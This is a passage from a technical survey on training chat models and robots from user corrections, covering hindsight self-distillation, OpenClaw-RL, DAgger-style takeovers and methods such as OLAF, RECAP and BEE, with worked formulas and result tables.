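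The filters mattered more than the feedback. Training on guided rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on standard benchmarks with the filters, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without them. Some of what the model learned may therefore come from the reward model's scoring. Human judges also favored the trained model, however, as o3 did. Ten people who each compared answers to 50 messages preferred it to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

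Jin and colleagues also tried the method on reasoning, for which they had no suitable conversations with real people. Instead, they simulated a user who responded to 10,000 faulty solutions to maths problems. The user pointed to the first wrong step with a remark such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error," but never gave the right answer. After training on the rewrites, the model's average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The largest gain was on GPQA, a science test, where accuracy rose from 26.3% to 33.1% even though the training problems were all mathematical.

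These simulated users were unusually reliable because their chat messages took the location of each mistake from human annotations. The researchers also don't report a version that rewrote the solutions without the location of the mistake, so we don't know how much the remarks contributed.

A rewrite can also change more than the user asked for, and training on it will teach the extra changes too. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) found this with image generators. When an image missed a requirement, a second model, the critic, wrote an expanded prompt to guide the generator. Training on these prompts taught the generator to replace plain backgrounds with scenery the critic tended to add, while its ability to follow requests barely improved. Generators also learned to add sunsets, cold light or vintage film effects from critics that often included them. A chatbot trained on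 rewrites could similarly pick up the rewriter's turns of phrase. Jin and colleagues' instruction about length guards against only one such habit.

### Scoring the old answer again

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this by reusing the answer the user received instead of generating a new one. They show the model the original conversation again, adding the user's next message and an instruction to let it guide the answer. The model's predictions given this extra information form the *hindsight policy*. The system then calculates how probable each token of the original answer is with the user's message and without it.

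If x is the conversation, o the user's reply, y_i a token of the old answer and y_{<i} the tokens before it, the token's advantage is

$$A_i=\log\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})-\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

The advantage is positive if the user's reply makes the token look better, and negative if worse.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only". The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the calculation:

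| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The comma gets most of the penalty because the answer should have stopped there. The words "is wet" get none because they are still the natural way to finish a sentence that begins "YES, water". A score of −1 for the whole answer would have lowered the probability of all five tokens, including the "YES" that the user wanted.

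The update is the one COACH uses, with a separate advantage for each token in place of the trainer's feedback. It can also be written as *self-distillation*, in which a model learns to match its own predictions made with extra information. The loss is then

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big),$$

where the bar means that training treats the hindsight policy as fixed. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the two versions give the same update on average when the answer comes from the model being trained. They call the method SDPO, for self-distillation policy optimisation.

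Their main training data came from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations that show signs of feedback. About 14,000 of these had at least one follow-up message, and they yielded around 50,000 combinations of context, answer and reply. The researchers trained four models and tested each one before and after:

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B-SFT | Olmo3-7B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
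| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 34.3 → 35.2 | 50.4 → 51.8 |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 80.2 → 80.4 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 23.7 → 24.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

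Only Qwen3-4B's score on hard prompts, which are mostly maths and coding, fell by more than 0.1 points. The same model made by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval. Many of the other gains are under one point and are reported without margins of error, so the safest conclusion is that the training did little harm and helped the models follow instructions somewhat better.

The models did more than copy the logged answers. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers directly lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because some of the answers came from older and weaker models.

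In principle, the method doesn't need a classifier to find feedback first. In a plot of 24 follow-up messages, the advantages were close to zero when the message had nothing to do with the answer, as when a user who had asked for an email next typed "What is 27\*4?" But selecting the data still helped. With selected data, Qwen3-8B gained 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and 1.5 on hard prompts. With randomly chosen WildChat conversations, it gained 1.4 on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on hard prompts.

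The method works less well when a user adds a requirement. After the user wrote "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone", words like "Hey" and "Quick" in a draft email got large negative advantages. That makes sense if she had wanted a formal email all along, but if she had asked for a friendly note, liked it, and then wanted a second version for her manager, the same calculation would penalise the model for doing what she asked.

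A correction can also contain information that the model can't be expected to have. When the developer with the spreadsheet writes "The dates are day first", the hindsight policy can read the dates correctly because her message is in its input. The model in training doesn't see the message, so it may learn to assume that dates are day first for everyone. *DemoPSD* (2026) calls this problem *privileged information leakage*, in which a student learns cues tied to information it won't have in use. A later method, *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026), keeps a list of hypotheses about each user and shows it to both the student and the teacher, which gives the student some basis for predicting what this person will want.

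Training on one user's reactions can work quickly. Kleine Buening and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to simulate a user who liked concise, casual summaries for beginners. After Qwen3-4B was trained on 50 interactions with this user, its summaries beat the untrained version's more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. However, Qwen3-8B also judged these comparisons, and it was instructed to ignore factual correctness. The experiment therefore shows that the model can learn a style from reactions, but not whether its summaries stayed accurate.

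### The user's hidden reward

The researchers also give a theoretical argument that the method serves users. They suppose that a user has a hidden reward r(x, y) for each answer, and show that under idealised assumptions the advantage of the whole answer, averaged over the replies the user might send, is

$$r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y),$$

where Z is a normalising term. The argument depends on three assumptions:

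- Users choose what to type next much as they choose feedback in Jeon and colleagues' formula. If p(o | x) is how common a reply is in general and r(x, y, o) is the user's reward when reply o follows answer y, then p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) exp(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y).
- The hindsight policy updates by Bayes' rule, so π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) p(o | x, y).
- The reward for an answer, r(x, y), is the average of r(x, y, o) over the replies the user might send after it.

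Kleine Buening and colleagues say that a neural network doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule. If it did in the YES-or-NO example, the complaint would make it consider the long answer *more* probable, because "I said YES or NO only" is a much more likely reply to "YES, water is wet" than to "YES". The method works in this example because the prompt tells the model to use the complaint as guidance for a better answer, not to guess what the user was complaining about.

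Even if all three assumptions held, the method wouldn't necessarily maximise the user's reward, because Z depends on the answer. Suppose an excellent answer is worth 10 to the user and a terrible one −10, whatever she types next. Then log Z is 10 for the first and −10 for the second, and both have an average advantage of zero. Under these assumptions, the average advantage is the KL divergence between the replies this answer gets and the replies users send in general. An answer that reliably provokes an unusual complaint would therefore score well, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

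### Scores and hints in OpenClaw-RL

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer. Wang and colleagues' system hosts OpenClaw's model on a server and collects the user message or tool output that follows each action. Judging and training run separately from the assistant, so users don't have to wait for them.

A judge model extracts two signals from each message. It rates the agent's action +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority rating becomes the score. Its instructions treat any request for a change as negative, which makes the judge decisive but also counts new requirements against the agent. If the judge finds information in the message that would have improved the action, it condenses that information into a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Read the file before answering." A message like "thanks, looks good" gets a score but no hint.

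The model with the hint in its input then acts as a teacher, in the same way as the hindsight policy. The two signals enter a single loss for each token,

$$\mathcal{L}_i=w_{\mathrm{score}}\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\mathrm{score}}+w_{\mathrm{hint}}\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\mathrm{hint}},$$

with both weights set to 1. The score term applies the same number to every token of the action, while the hint term pushes individual tokens up or down. When there is no hint, the hint term is zero.

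A poor hint can make the teacher's predictions so different from the model's own that training becomes unstable. The system therefore generates three hints and keeps the one that gives the most overlap between the teacher's predictions and the model's. To measure overlap, it counts how many of their four most probable tokens the two share at each position, then adds up the counts over the whole reply. Suppose the model's four most probable first tokens are "The", "I", "Based" and "Let". A hint that leads the teacher to favour "I", "Let", "The" and "First" scores three at that position, while a vaguer hint that leads it to favour "Sorry", "Sure", "The" and "Apologies" scores one.

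This favours hints the model can act on by adjusting what it already tends to do. It doesn't test whether a hint is true, and it could pass over a good hint that calls for a very different answer. In tests with Qwen3-32B, the agent needed 12.5 sessions to learn users' preferences with hints chosen this way and 16.1 with randomly selected ones, which was no better than the 15.8 it needed with scores alone.

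As a further safeguard, the system limits the difference in log-probability between teacher and student to the range −1 to +1 for each token. The comma in the earlier example would count as −1 instead of −3.

To measure how fast the agent adapts, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B play three users working on school maths problems. The student disliked answers that looked AI-generated, with bold text or numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens. The teacher wanted friendly remarks with phrases such as "well done!" None of them stated the preference in the opening message, and the agent succeeded once its first reply satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions. However, the published prompt for the student describes a learner who wants clear explanations and must not ask for the answer to look like his own work, so it is unclear which student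 the agent faced.

The table gives the average number of sessions over five runs with Qwen3-4B, a small model. Mem0 and Cognee are memory systems.

| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The 10.3-session figure depends on the three users sharing a model. When the agent learned from one user at a time, it was no faster than the memory systems, and for the student it was slower, taking 19.2 sessions against 13.4 for Mem0. Wang and colleagues suspect that sharing helps because the three preferences are related. The users also gave the agent different tasks, so it could tell from the task which style to use. Two users who wanted opposite things from the same task would be a harder test.

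All three preferences were also matters of style that a short program could check. Real users want things that are harder to specify, and they don't repeat the same complaint until the agent gets it right. The experiment shows that the whole pipeline works, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many conversations a real user would need.

### How much the words add to a score

The three methods need different things from a log and tend to fail in different places:

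| | Rewriting | Hindsight policy | OpenClaw-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A way to find follow-ups, a new answer, and a reward model to filter it | A second pass over the old answer | A judge that writes scores and hints |
| What it compares | Two whole answers | Each token with and without the user's reply | Each token with and without a hint, plus a score for the whole action |
| How it uses "thanks" | It doesn't | It reinforces the answer if the model takes the word as approval | As +1 |
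| Where it tends to fail | The rewrite contains changes nobody asked for | The model is too weak to interpret the reply, or the user has added a requirement | The judge misreads the message |

In the OpenClaw-RL results, the agent took about twice as long with hints alone as with scores alone, even though words contain more information than a score. One likely reason is that only some messages contain a usable hint, whereas almost any reaction can be scored. The way the system uses the words also matters. The method combining hints and scores needed 10.3 sessions when it considered the four most probable tokens, but 31.0 when it considered only the token the agent had produced, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do in their experiments.

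A correction makes a better training target when it points to the mistake. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared three kinds of feedback for training a model: a right-or-wrong score, a correct solution to the problem, and a step-by-step critique of the model's own reasoning. The critique beat the score by 16.11 percentage points and the correct solution by 5.27. It changed the model's predictions mainly at the steps where its reasoning had failed. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which a teacher model began to favour self-correcting phrases after an error only when it had been told what was wrong, not when it had just seen the right solution. In both studies a language model wrote the critiques, and it writes much more fully than most users do.

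A typical complaint is closer to the terse messages an agent gets from software. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) describes an agent that invented a customer's identity details, looked them up and got back only "user not found". The message doesn't mention the invention, so the system first condenses what happened later into a short note for the turn where the agent went wrong. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) found that performance declined when a model had one attempt at each task and learned from the raw feedback. Having the teacher first work out why the attempt had failed reduced the number of tasks the model always got wrong. Agents in live use normally get one attempt per task, so Wang and colleagues' extra step of writing a hint is probably worthwhile, although it also gives the judge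 a chance to misinterpret the user.

More recent tests have made self-distillation look less dependable in general. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) retested SDPO on code, science, tool use and maths, and found that its gains didn't consistently carry over to new problems. The study attributes most of them to overfitting or to reasoning habits the model already had. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) found that showing a teacher the feedback improved agents only modestly, and proposes also training the model to predict the feedback. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of work on mathematical reasoning, identifies the main failure as *collapse*, in which the model gradually loses alternative ways of solving a problem. None of this work used complaints from chat users, and researchers still disagree about how much the content of feedback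 helps in chat.

Correct answers may need different training from incorrect ones. *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that self-distillation on answers that were already right can cause collapse. Its method trains the model to imitate correct answers and uses feedback only on incorrect ones. A live system could do the same if it had a way to identify which answers were correct.

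### When the correction is wrong

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Canberra", and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." A system that uses only scores would record −1 and make "Canberra" less likely. Methods that use the words of the correction can do more damage, because they can also train the model to answer "Sydney".

With rewriting, the model may produce a new answer that names Sydney, and this answer would become the preferred one if it passed the filters. A competent reward model should detect this mistake from the text alone. It couldn't detect the mistake if a developer misremembered the date format of her own spreadsheet, because it has no access to the file and the rewritten script would look just as good as the original.

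The hindsight policy has no filter, so the outcome depends on how much the user's message lowers the probability the model gives its original answer. If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 before the message and 0.90 after it, the advantage is only −0.05. If the probability falls to 0.20, the advantage is −1.56, and training will weaken a correct answer. In OpenClaw-RL, the per-token limit would clip this to −1. But the judge's instructions treat a correction as a negative signal, so "Canberra" would probably also get a score of −1. A majority vote wouldn't help much, because every vote comes from the same judge reading the same message.

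*Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites earlier work in which models frequently abandoned correct answers when challenged, and finds that how models respond to a challenge depends on how much they can write before answering. When a model can reason first, even an uninformative challenge can help it correct itself. The hindsight policy can't reason first, because it only assigns probabilities to an existing answer. This may make it more likely to accept a false correction, though the study didn't test that.

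*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) argues that self-distillation should tolerate flawed information better than fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning on a flawed text treats every word as correct, whereas a self-distillation teacher that reads the same text still bases its predictions on what the model has already learned. The argument concerns text the model generated for itself. It is less reassuring when a confident user is wrong, because a teacher that defers to the user will pass the error on to the student.

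One possible remedy is to make models harder to mislead before they start learning from users. *Pigeonholing* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning on problems with deliberate errors in the conversation, rewarding the model for answering correctly anyway. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the hindsight prompt include principles for interpreting feedback, and Wang and colleagues call for stronger filtering of misleading corrections, but neither group tested its suggestion.

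## Correcting robots by voice and by taking control

When a robot makes a wrong movement, it changes the situation it has to deal with next. Suppose a robot arm has learned to pick up a cup by copying a person. If it knocks the cup sideways, the cup is now somewhere it never stood in the demonstrations, so the arm's next movement is likely to be wrong too. People can help by telling the robot what to do or by taking over the controls, and both supply examples from situations that the demonstrations lacked.

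### How small errors add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how fast such errors can grow. In plain imitation, an expert demonstrates the task and the robot learns to make the same choices in the same situations. Its expected cost then satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\varepsilon T^2.$$

π is the robot's policy, π* is the expert's, and J is the expected total cost of an attempt, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. T is the number of steps, and ε is the probability that the robot chooses differently from the expert in the situations the expert met. T is squared because the robot has T chances to make its first mistake and may then do everything wrong for up to T steps.

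With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 10, whereas a robot whose mistakes stayed isolated would make only 0.1 mistakes per attempt. The bound is a worst case, but real examples can come fairly close to it. Ross and colleagues cite a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. It errs once in 1,000 predictions when given the correct previous item, but when it relies on its own previous output, each error persists until another cancels it. With these numbers, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps.

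Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the robot learns to copy the demonstrations.
2. The robot attempts the task with its current policy and makes its own mistakes.
3. For each situation the robot reached, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
4. The system adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
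5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the developers keep the version that does best on a test.

In the early rounds, the expert can also take some of the steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't spend its time in situations a better one would never reach. This is a more precise argument for on-policy data than any from the work on chatbots, because the robot's own behaviour determines which situations it has to handle. The bound becomes

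$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,\varepsilon\,T,$$

where ε is now the error rate in the situations the robot itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. With u = 5, the extra cost is at most 5 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.5, compared with 10 for plain imitation.

That comparison somewhat favors DAgger, because matching the expert 999 times in 1,000 is harder in the situations the robot gets itself into than in tidy demonstrations. The full guarantee also adds a constant and requires a number of training rounds that grows roughly in proportion to u × T. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. But if one mistake, such as smashing a glass, can ruin the rest of the attempt, u may be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 10.

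DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. In the Mario test, the expert was a planning program, which could name the right action in any situation. People find that harder, and Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that they have to do it without being fully in control. Someone turning a steering wheel that doesn't steer the car can't feel the effect of each turn, so the recorded turns are likely to be worse than the person's normal driving. The method is also less safe, because the unfinished policy is still driving. Later researchers have mostly avoided these problems by letting people speak or by handing them the controls.

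### Three early systems for spoken corrections

Three systems from 2023 and 2024 use a person's words in different ways. In LILAC, the person and the robot share control. Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, had users steer a robot arm with an ordinary joystick. The joystick has two axes, but the arm's hand can move in three directions and rotate in three more. The system therefore has to decide what each push of the stick means:

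$$a=B(s,c)\,z.$$

The two numbers in z describe the joystick's position, the six in a describe the movement of the robot's hand, and the table of numbers B converts z into a. B depends on the situation s and on c, the latest thing the user said. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the joystick down brings the hand towards the book. If the book then reaches the shelf at the wrong angle, the user can say "tilt down a little bit", after which pushing left adjusts the angle.

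"Tilt down" means the same thing anywhere, but "towards the blue marker" depends on where the marker is. GPT-3, an early large language model, sorted remarks into these two groups. The system ignored object positions for the first group, so it could learn "to the left" from one example instead of several recorded in different places.

Twelve university students each tried three of five desk tasks, such as sliding a book into a gap with a few millimetres to spare. They completed significantly more tasks with LILAC than with the same kind of joystick control without corrections, or with a robot that worked alone after one instruction. The robot working alone was a weak baseline because it had learned from only 50 full demonstrations and a small set of corrections, and had no human help. The joystick comparison is fairer, and it suggests that being able to change the controls partway through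 a task is useful.

However, some participants soon abandoned the original controls and did most of the task in correction mode, moving the hand along one axis at a time. LILAC also interpreted each remark separately, so it couldn't follow "no, the other way", and users' remarks didn't improve the robot's next attempt.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, built OLAF to give corrections a lasting effect on a robot's behavior. The user watches the robot, presses a stop button when it seems to be failing, and says what it should have done. In the experiments, users typed their corrections. OLAF gives GPT-4 the correction, the positions of the robot and the objects, and a list of simple movements such as "left" or "down". GPT-4 picks the movement that best fits the correction, and OLAF adds it to each recorded action from just before the stop.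 OLAF then trains the robot's policy on the edited recording and the original demonstrations. The recording pairs the new actions with camera images, so the robot can learn to move towards a cup, for example, rather than always moving left.

The researchers tested OLAF on four simulated tasks, including threading and operating a coffee machine. The table gives the average success rate over the four:

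| What the robot learned from | Average success |
|---|---|
| Its own attempts, unchanged | 46.0% |
| Attempts rewritten by GPT-4 without the user's words | 55.4% |
| Attempts rewritten using short remarks ("Move closer to the cup") | 57.4% |
| Attempts rewritten using detailed directions ("Move to the left to grasp the cup") | 63.8% |

As with Jin and colleagues' rewritten chat answers, more than half of the improvement didn't depend on what the user said. GPT-4 could often guess what had gone wrong from the task and when the user had pressed stop. Short remarks added only two points, and detailed directions added another six.

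On a real robot arm, OLAF used typed corrections along with takeovers. It succeeded in 25 of 34 attempts at one task and 24 of 34 at another, while a robot that copied the same recordings unchanged succeeded in 12 and 18. These results come from one training run per method, and one student wrote all the corrections. GPT-4 couldn't see the scene, so OLAF needed another program to turn object positions into numbers.

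*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) splits the robot's policy in two, so that the user's words don't have to be translated into movements after the fact. A high-level policy looks at the camera images and issues an instruction in words, such as "pick up the sponge", and a low-level policy turns the instruction into movements of two arms. When the user says "stop" and then "move a bit to the left", those words replace the high-level instruction and the robot obeys immediately. The system saves the words with the images and later trains the high-level policy to give the same instruction itself in a similar situation, without changing the low-level policy.

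Shi and colleagues compare this to DAgger, except that the person gives instructions instead of movements. The robot's mistakes still determine which situations enter the data, but the person only has to say what the robot should do next, which most people can do without handling the controls. The operators in these experiments had no background in computer science or robotics.

The robot packed three objects into a small plastic bag, made trail mix and cleaned sticky sweets off a plate. The researchers measured success at several stages of each task. The table shows the gain at each stage, in percentage points, over the robot before any corrections:

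| Task | With a person correcting it live | Working alone after training on corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | 25–50 | 20–45 |
| Making trail mix | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 15–25 | 15–25 |

Before this training, the high-level policy rarely issued corrections, even though its original data contained some. Afterwards, it issued commands such as opening the gripper wider before trying again, or wiggling an object that had caught on the bag. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so a gain of 15 percentage points is three more successes, and the smaller gains could be partly luck.

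The robot often failed even with a person directing it, because the low-level policy couldn't carry out every instruction well. The robot's performance under live correction is therefore a rough upper limit on what it can achieve by improving the high-level policy alone, and Shi and colleagues say the trained robot was already close to that limit. Further improvement would have to come from a low-level policy that carries out instructions better.

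### Finding words that the robot will follow

Much of the work since then uses *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large networks that map camera images and an instruction to movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes Hi Robot, a system with the same two-level design as *Yell At Your Robot*. A vision-language model interprets open-ended requests and live corrections, and passes short instructions to a VLA called π0. The user no longer has to stick to phrases close to those in one robot's training data.

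It is still hard to predict how a VLA will respond to a given phrase. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) report that instructions with much the same meaning can produce drastically different movements, and that a VLA may ignore an instruction altogether. A user could therefore give a clear correction to a robot that has the necessary skill and see no improvement.

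Jeong and colleagues left the VLA unchanged and trained a second model to find effective wording. This model first learned to describe what a robot was doing in videos. Another language model then produced 16 variations on each sequence of descriptions, and the researchers ran the robot with each sequence to see which raised its success rate. The second model learned to produce the successful sequences.

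This model monitors the scene during a task, so it can correct the robot partway through. In one test, the robot put a green cube in the correct blue basket and a person moved the cube back. With only the original instruction, the robot then put it in the wrong basket. The steering model detected the change and gave the robot the instruction "Put the green block in the blue bin", and the robot succeeded. On another VLA, steering raised success at sorting cubes from 40.0% to 76.7% over 30 trials.

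Steering a robot with extra instructions can also make it perform worse. The researchers trained a predictor of how much steering would help, and tested it on situations where they already knew how much it helped. They then set a threshold that only one in ten of the cases where steering was harmful would pass. If the prediction is below the threshold, the robot keeps the original instruction. On real hardware, this reduced steering from 61.11% of the harmful cases to 2.22%, and the model still steered in nearly all the cases where it helped. The one-in-ten limit holds only if new situations resemble those used to set the threshold.

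No live speaker took part, so this isn't yet a way of learning from users. But a robot could use the same technique to rephrase a person's correction into words that its VLA responds to. The result is also a reason to check whether a correction is likely to help before following it, since the systems from 2023 and 2024 followed every correction.

### Taking over the controls

Some corrections are easier to show than to describe. Guiding a plug into a socket takes many tiny adjustments, and the plug may slip before a person can describe them. In a takeover, the person steers the robot through the difficult part, usually with a joystick or virtual-reality controller, and then returns control to the robot.

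Kelly and colleagues introduced human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), in which the person decides when to take over. The person has full control while correcting the robot, so their steering takes effect. In simulated and real driving, HG-DAgger did better than both the original DAgger and plain imitation. It also learns a limit on the policy's uncertainty, which helps to predict where the finished policy will drive badly.

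The disadvantage is that someone has to watch the robot the whole time. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) instead lets the robot ask for help when a situation looks new or risky, and limits how often it asks. One person could then look after several robots. But a robot can't ask for help with a mistake it doesn't recognise, so letting it decide when to ask makes most sense where its risk estimates have proved reliable.

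A full record of a takeover includes the camera footage, the robot's intended action, the operator's action, when control changed hands, and how the attempt ended. Developers can use this record in different ways. Suppose a robot is pushing a plug in at an angle and the operator takes over and straightens it. If the robot is trained to imitate the operator, it learns to straighten a crooked plug. Other methods treat the takeover as a sign of failure, for example by giving a reward of −1 to the actions just before it. The robot then learns to avoid getting the plug crooked in the first place, although the penalty doesn't indicate which actions it should take instead.

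Imitation alone can't make the robot better than its operator, and it may teach the robot the mistake as well as the correction. In the OLAF experiments, a robot that copied whole recordings could learn to drop an object because the recording included the drop. Treating takeovers as failures is also unreliable, because people sometimes step in when nothing is wrong, as some Claude Code users did.

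The company Physical Intelligence combines takeovers with rewards in π*0.6, a VLA that improves through practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, call the training method RECAP. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with an expert taking over to correct a mistake, and someone labels the outcome as a success or failure. A second network, the value function, learns from all the recordings to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. The advantage of an action is then

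$$A=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t),$$

where r is the reward for each step, o is what the robot observes, and V is the value function's estimate of the total reward still to come. Suppose each step costs 1. The value function expects 300 more steps before the robot picks up an espresso cup, and 200 more when it looks again 50 steps later. The advantage is −50 − 200 + 300 = +50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of expectations. If it had knocked the cup over and now needed 400 more steps, the advantage would be −150.

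RECAP trains the policy on all the recorded actions, including the bad ones, with an extra input that marks each action as better or worse than a certain standard. When the robot is deployed, the developers set that input to "better". Suppose that in one situation the recordings show a high grip 60% of the time and a low grip 40%, but the low grip makes up 80% of the actions marked "better". With the input set to "better", the policy will use the low grip 80% of the time. Marking the actions this way lets the policy learn from demonstrations, its own failures and people's rescues, even if the data came from older versions of the policy.

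According to the company, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Most robot studies don't offer results from practical work like this. But the method combined practice, outcome labels and takeovers, so the results don't show how much the takeovers contributed. The people taking over were experts, unlike most owners of a household robot.

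### Learning which parts of a correction to trust

An operator's corrections are more precise in some respects than in others. Someone hanging up a bag of crisps may always raise it to the same height but turn it slightly differently each time. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method based on this difference. A VLA proposes a movement for the robot, and a smaller policy learns to adjust it. When the operator takes over, the system records the proposal and the correction together.

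From these pairs, a *correction model* learns to predict two things for each dimension of movement, such as the angle of one joint. One is the position the operator would choose, â, and the other is how much the operator's choices tend to vary, σ. The adjusting policy then looks for the movement a with the highest expected reward, while also staying fairly close to the VLA's proposal and keeping

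$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{(a_j-\hat a_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

below a fixed limit, where D is the number of dimensions. Suppose the operator's corrections vary by 0.1 in one joint and 0.3 in another. A deviation of 0.15 adds 2.25 to the sum in the first joint but only 0.25 in the second. The robot therefore follows the operator closely where the operator is consistent, and has more freedom to find something better where the operator isn't. The limit isn't absolute. If the policy breaks it in some situation, the penalty there grows.

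The noisy-choice model described earlier usually uses a single number for a person's reliability, whereas BEE estimates reliability separately for each dimension. On the phone-charging task, the spread of the operator's corrections was about three times as large for the least consistent of the arm's seven joints as for the most consistent, and the correction model's estimates followed the same pattern.

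Zhao and colleagues tested BEE on three real tasks and one simulated one. The robot plugged in a phone charger, hung a packet of snacks on a rack by the hole in its wrapper, and laid a piece of cloth over a frame. In simulation, it put a bowl on a plate. They compared BEE with two other methods that improve a VLA through practice. RLT also learns from takeovers, but replaces the VLA's recorded proposal with the operator's correction. DSRL can't use corrections at all. The table shows success rates, each from three rounds of 20 trials:

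| Task | VLA before practice | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Snack hanging | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Cloth aligning | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Bowl placing (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

The averages are correct, but they combine success rates measured in different ways. For phone charging and cloth aligning, the researchers measured success only on the last, delicate phase, after the unchanged VLA had brought the robot into position. For snack hanging and bowl placing, they measured success on the whole task. A cloth attempt counted as a success if the overlap between cloth and target exceeded 0.85 at any point during the attempt (1 is a perfect match).

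Every method had 90 practice attempts on each real-world task, which for BEE and RLT included about 20 recorded in advance with human corrections. The comparison therefore tests how fast each method learns. With about three times as much online data, RLT reached 96.7% on phone charging, so BEE's advantage there was mostly that it learned faster. The researchers wrote their own version of RLT because no public code existed. In the simulated task, both methods' results varied so much between rounds that the difference between them may not be real.

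Snack hanging provides the best evidence for BEE. The VLA never succeeded at it before practice. After practice, the success rate was 85% with BEE and 21.7% with RLT. When the researchers used a single limit for the whole movement instead of treating each dimension separately, BEE did far worse on this task, though it still did well at phone charging. Training the policy directly on the operator's raw corrections also did badly.

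When Zhao and colleagues used DAgger to train the same phone-charging VLA to imitate the operator's corrections, its success rate fell from 90.0% to 63.3%. This doesn't contradict the bound Ross and colleagues proved, because it applies to a robot that has learned to match its expert with few errors. With 90 attempts and inconsistent corrections, the robot may not learn to match the expert that closely, and it can lose some of the skill it already had.

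BEE assumes that consistent corrections are good. If an operator always holds the charger slightly too high, the correction model will predict this habit with confidence, and the policy will have little freedom to deviate from it. Zhao and colleagues also say that the estimates are less reliable where there are few corrections.

### Late, clumsy and conflicting corrections

Liu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that users take one to two seconds to notice that a robot has started to go wrong and stop it. In BEE's real tasks, where the robot makes 30 movements a second, this delay leaves 30 to 60 faulty movements in the recording before each takeover. A robot that copies the recording will learn them too.

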